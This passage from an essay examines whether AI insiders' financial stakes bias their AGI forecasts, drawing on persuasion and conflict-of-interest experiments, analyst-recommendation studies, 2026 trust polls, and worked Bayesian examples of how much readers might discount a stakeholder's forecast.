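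Investment is also a weak test of whether Aschenbrenner understood the technology. Companies build data centres when they expect AI to pay off, so construction shows what buyers believe, and a persuasive essay that predicts heavy spending can help to cause it. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that Microsoft had so far in 2026 signed contracts worth over $300 billion for 10 gigawatts of capacity, to be delivered in late 2027 and 2028. Aschenbrenner forecast a single training cluster of that size in 2028. The contracts make it more plausible that enough electricity will be available, but one company's total capacity isn't a single cluster, and we can't infer from either when AGI will arrive.

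### Why the record says little about stakes

All four insider forecasts from 2024 that can be scored came from Aschenbrenner. Altman's is not due for years, and no outcome could prove Amodei's wrong. So far, comparing insiders with everyone else mostly means comparing Aschenbrenner with everyone else, which is not enough to conclude that people with money at stake forecast better.

His four forecasts also depend on each other. If spending on computing rises quickly, Nvidia's revenue rises with it, and models probably get better at exams. Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of independent observations, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.7, which is only a guess, his four forecasts are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

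The larger problem is that almost everyone in the table with a large financial stake expected fast progress, while most people without one expected slow progress. Progress turned out to be fast, so the first group looked good. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same people would have looked foolish, and many readers would have blamed their shares.

Separating the effect of a financial stake from the effect of expecting fast progress requires optimists with little to gain and pessimists with a lot. Kokotajlo kept his date of 2027 after putting his OpenAI shares at risk, and Metaculus users, who had no shares, gave fairly early dates. Both have done better than the survey on capability. LeCun wrongly claimed that language models would not learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, years before he raised money on his doubts about them. These cases suggest that accuracy since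 2024 has depended on whether people expected rapid progress, regardless of what they owned, but there are far too few cases to measure the effect of a stake.

The next deadlines for Aschenbrenner's forecast about an automated researcher and Marcus's about ten tasks both fall at the end of 2027. Both outcomes depend largely on the same progress in AI, so together they will provide little more evidence than one would alone.

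## How readers react to a stake, and how large the discount should be

The record since 2024 is too limited to show how much a stake worsens an AGI forecast, so readers have to choose a discount themselves. Experiments suggest that people easily notice a speaker's vested interest but are bad at judging how much to discount what the speaker says.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

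In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal was equally disreputable in both versions, but he stood to gain from being believed only when he argued for weaker courts. In that version he had almost no effect on the students. When he argued for stronger law enforcement he was very persuasive, according to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly.

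In a 1978 study of the reasoning behind this, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a speech in which a politician sided with environmentalists against a company that was polluting a river. Students who had expected him to favour business, because of his background or his audience, thought him less biased and agreed with him more than those who had expected him to side with the environmentalists.

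The researchers distinguished "knowledge bias", where a speaker honestly reports a one-sided view, from "reporting bias", where a speaker knows better but says what suits the audience. In the AGI debate, selection and motivated belief would produce something like knowledge bias, while sales talk is reporting bias.

By this logic, an executive who forecasts early AGI during a funding round should persuade few people, because they expect an executive to say that. But the effect may depend on how closely people read the forecast. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the speaker's likability, while the others did the opposite. Likability isn't a stake, so the result applies only loosely here,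 but it suggests that casual readers of a long essay on AGI will react mostly to its author.

Readers who discount a source may not continue to do so. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first but came to accept it as they forgot where they had read it. Someone who dismissed "AGI by 2027" because of Aschenbrenner's fund may later forget the fund, remember the date, and come to accept the forecast.

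### When disclosure makes the advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that telling people about a conflict of interest can backfire. In the experiment, 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made their own guess.

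The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators and others for high ones, and told only some estimators about the conflict. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
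| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's typical error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators should have subtracted $4 more to compensate, but the gap between suggestion and guess widened by only about $2.50, and even that could be due to chance. Cain and his co-authors suggest that disclosure may increase exaggeration because advisers inflate their advice to cancel the discount they expect, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

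In the jar experiment, students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the mean guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. Estimators still did worse with disclosure because their guesses were more scattered, though the drop in their pay was of borderline statistical significance.

Cain and his colleagues designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser while estimating the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

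Advisers with a conflict also gave private estimates of the jars that were more than $1 higher than those of other advisers, even though they earned a bonus for getting these estimates right. The difference could be chance, but it is what you would expect if some had begun to believe their own advice.

Warnings may fail because people cannot ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an unpublished test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. One response is to write down your own date for AGI before reading anyone else's.

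Some later experiments found that disclosure does help. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback after each round often exposed those who had gone outside it. In another, listeners could trigger an automatic penalty for every liar. Cain was defending his own earlier results, but the objection applies well to AGI forecasts. Nobody knows the true date to within a narrow range, and an author who names 2027 without believing it can later say that it seemed reasonable at the time.

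### Large and small investors

Stock investors also have to allow for other people's incentives, and they have more money at risk than students guessing at coins. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts published recommendations. Large trades come mostly from institutions and small ones mostly from individuals.

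| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large traders treated each stock recommendation as about one step less favourable than its wording, and discounted it further if the analyst's bank had underwritten the shares. Small traders took the wording literally.

Not knowing who worked for whom explains only part of this. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004), an earlier version of the study, reports that only 4.5% of recommendations were negative, so anyone who followed them could have seen that they leaned upwards. Small traders also didn't favour analysts at firms that never underwrote shares, even though those analysts are easy to identify and their recommendations had the least upward bias.

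The difference was costly in the worst cases. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) covers 50 episodes in which analysts publicly recommended shares they privately doubted. Institutions cut their holdings during these episodes, while most small trades were purchases.

### What polls show about trust in AI companies

Americans say they distrust the people who run AI companies. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33% had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). A CNBC poll that August surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34. Of these, 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*), and about three in four did not trust Amodei (The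 News International, 2026, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*). Amodei himself said that Americans always suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Common Dreams, 2026).

Anthropic got a similar answer when it surveyed almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to the technology site Tokenfeed.

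None of these polls isolates the effect of a financial stake. People may distrust Altman because of his shares, his politics, his power or the industry's record on privacy. Politics clearly matters. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026), although both groups were rating a company with the same financial interests. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 well-known companies in the same poll, a few months before young people rated its chief executive so poorly.

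The polls are also poor evidence of how people read the forecasts in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. People can also tell a pollster that they distrust Altman without having to act on it. Small investors, for example, might well have said that they distrusted Wall Street while buying the shares its analysts recommended.

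Distrust of AI companies seems to depend partly on knowledge of AI. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that people who knew less about AI's abilities were more likely to rely on AI companies for guidance on its development. That resembles the gap between small and large investors, though heavy AI users and people in the tech industry were also fairly relaxed about the companies.

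People can distrust a speaker and still accept the message. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll followed warnings from industry figures, and Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that most people believed the warnings.

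*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that company leaders were also calling for a slowdown that autumn. To people who think a slowdown would cost the company money, an executive who asks for one looks a little like the criminal who wanted stronger courts. But the polls don't show that the warnings caused the fear, which could also have come from news of AI going wrong.

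An experiment could directly measure how a stake affects readers' estimates. Researchers would give everyone the same forecast, tell a random half that its author owns shares in an AI company and the other half that the author owns none, and ask everyone for their own estimate. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two averages.

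### The people who paid and the people who scoffed

Investors were putting money into Aschenbrenner's firm, OpenAI and Anthropic while critics were dismissing the 2024 forecasts as sales talk. Professional investors discount conflicted analysts more than amateur investors do, so these investments might seem to show that experts thought the stakes didn't matter.

Investors, though, didn't need to believe the forecast to invest. Suppose an investor gives an AI company a 10% chance of growing thirtyfold and a 90% chance of becoming worthless. On average the investment triples in value, so it is worth making even if the investor agrees with critics that the forecast is probably wrong. A large investor can also examine the company's accounts and contracts, and so has less need to rely on its chief executive's essays.

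The critics suffered no consequences for being too dismissive. An ordinary reader can't tell from either group's behaviour what discount to apply. The public has tended to side with the critics, at least on investment. Most Americans told YouGov (2026) in February that companies were investing too much in AI.

### Working out the discount

Take a reader who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date. An author with no stake would publish a forecast that it will arrive by then with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.3 if it is false. The reader's new estimate is

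(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%.

A stake matters if it makes the author readier to publish the forecast when it is false:

| Effect of the stake | Chance of publishing if true | Chance of publishing if false | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Even odds that it has no effect or doubles false forecasts | 0.9 | 0.45 | 33% |
| Doubles false forecasts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
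| Author would publish either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

If a stake doubles false forecasts, the reader's estimate rises by 7 points instead of 23, a discount of about two-thirds. The 33% row is for a reader who doesn't know whether the stake had any influence, as is usually the case.

Selection can raise the number of false forecasts even if every author is honest, so a reader can apply some discount without first deciding between selection and influence.

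We can only guess how much a stake raises the rate of false forecasts. Underwriters' analysts recommended buying 80% of the time, compared with 61% for other analysts. Raising the false forecast rate of 0.3 in the same proportion gives 0.39 and an estimate of 36%. This is only a rough guide, because many of the buy recommendations were right.

In this example, a stake alone never justifies an estimate below 20%. To go lower, a reader would have to think the author is more likely to publish the forecast when it is false than when it is true. A wish to raise money doesn't imply that, because an early date helps to raise money whether or not the forecast is true. That could be the case if, say, a company kept quiet about AGI when its research was going well, to avoid alerting rivals, and made bold forecasts when it was short of cash. But a reader would need separate evidence that the company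 behaved this way.

Several forecasts from people with a stake provide less combined evidence when their errors are related. If three authors each had the 0.9 and 0.6 in the table and their errors were independent, hearing all three would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 46%. The insiders who published forecasts in 2024 were far from independent, so the right figure is much closer to the 27% for one author.

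These calculations cover only the author's testimony. Suppose the essay also contains public figures on computing power, which the reader checks and judges to be twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. The figures double the odds regardless of who collected them, raising the reader's probability that AGI is near from 27% to 43%. But if the author's forecast rests on the same figures, the reader should give the testimony less weight to avoid counting them twice.

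### Making an interested forecast easier to trust

The simplest way for a forecaster with a stake to reduce the discount readers apply is to publish a list of holdings. The list is most useful if it includes amounts, purchase dates and any fees the forecaster hopes to earn. The dates show whether the belief or the investment came first.

The experiments with coins and houses show the limits of disclosure. It may encourage an author to exaggerate, and readers cannot tell from a list of shares how many years to add to the forecast date. Disclosure can also make an author seem more trustworthy. Cain gives the example of a doctor who admits to a patient that a drug's maker pays for her research. The patient concludes that she must know a lot about the drug.

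Forecasters have a harder time explaining away a wrong forecast if it was dated and checkable. Such forecasts work best with probabilities attached, since those given a 70% chance should come true about seven times in ten. But forecasters choose which claims to make, and can put dates on safe predictions, such as next year's test scores, while staying vague about AGI. Aschenbrenner was right about Nvidia's revenue, which is some reason to trust him on chip spending but less reason to trust him on when machines will replace researchers.

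If a forecaster publishes past errors, readers can use that record instead of the guesses in the table and correct for dates that are regularly too early. But forecasters can admit small mistakes and leave out large ones, so an outsider should keep the list. Readers may also learn little about a forecaster's AGI predictions from a long record of minor ones, and a forecaster who moves the date back every year can admit each miss without losing much.

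In some markets, the fear of losing clients may be enough to keep advisers honest. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports another experiment with coin jars, suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A client who gets bad advice about one jar can go to someone else for the next, but there is only one arrival of AGI to forecast, so competition may do less to keep AGI forecasters honest.

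Betting on the date can discourage an author from publishing a false forecast if the bet is large enough compared with the author's financial stake. Suppose an author privately gives AGI by 2027 a 10% chance, but publishing that date will bring in $1 million of fees. An even-money bet of $100,000 on AGI by 2027 would lose $80,000 on average, leaving the author $920,000 ahead. The bet would have to exceed $1.25 million for the author to lose money on average by publishing the false forecast.

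Bets also need a definition of AGI that both sides will still accept when the date comes. A sincere believer may refuse even a bet on good terms, because money could matter much less after AGI. To get around this second problem, the doubter usually pays at the start, and the believer pays back a larger sum if AGI hasn't arrived by the agreed date. The doubter then risks the believer being unable to repay.
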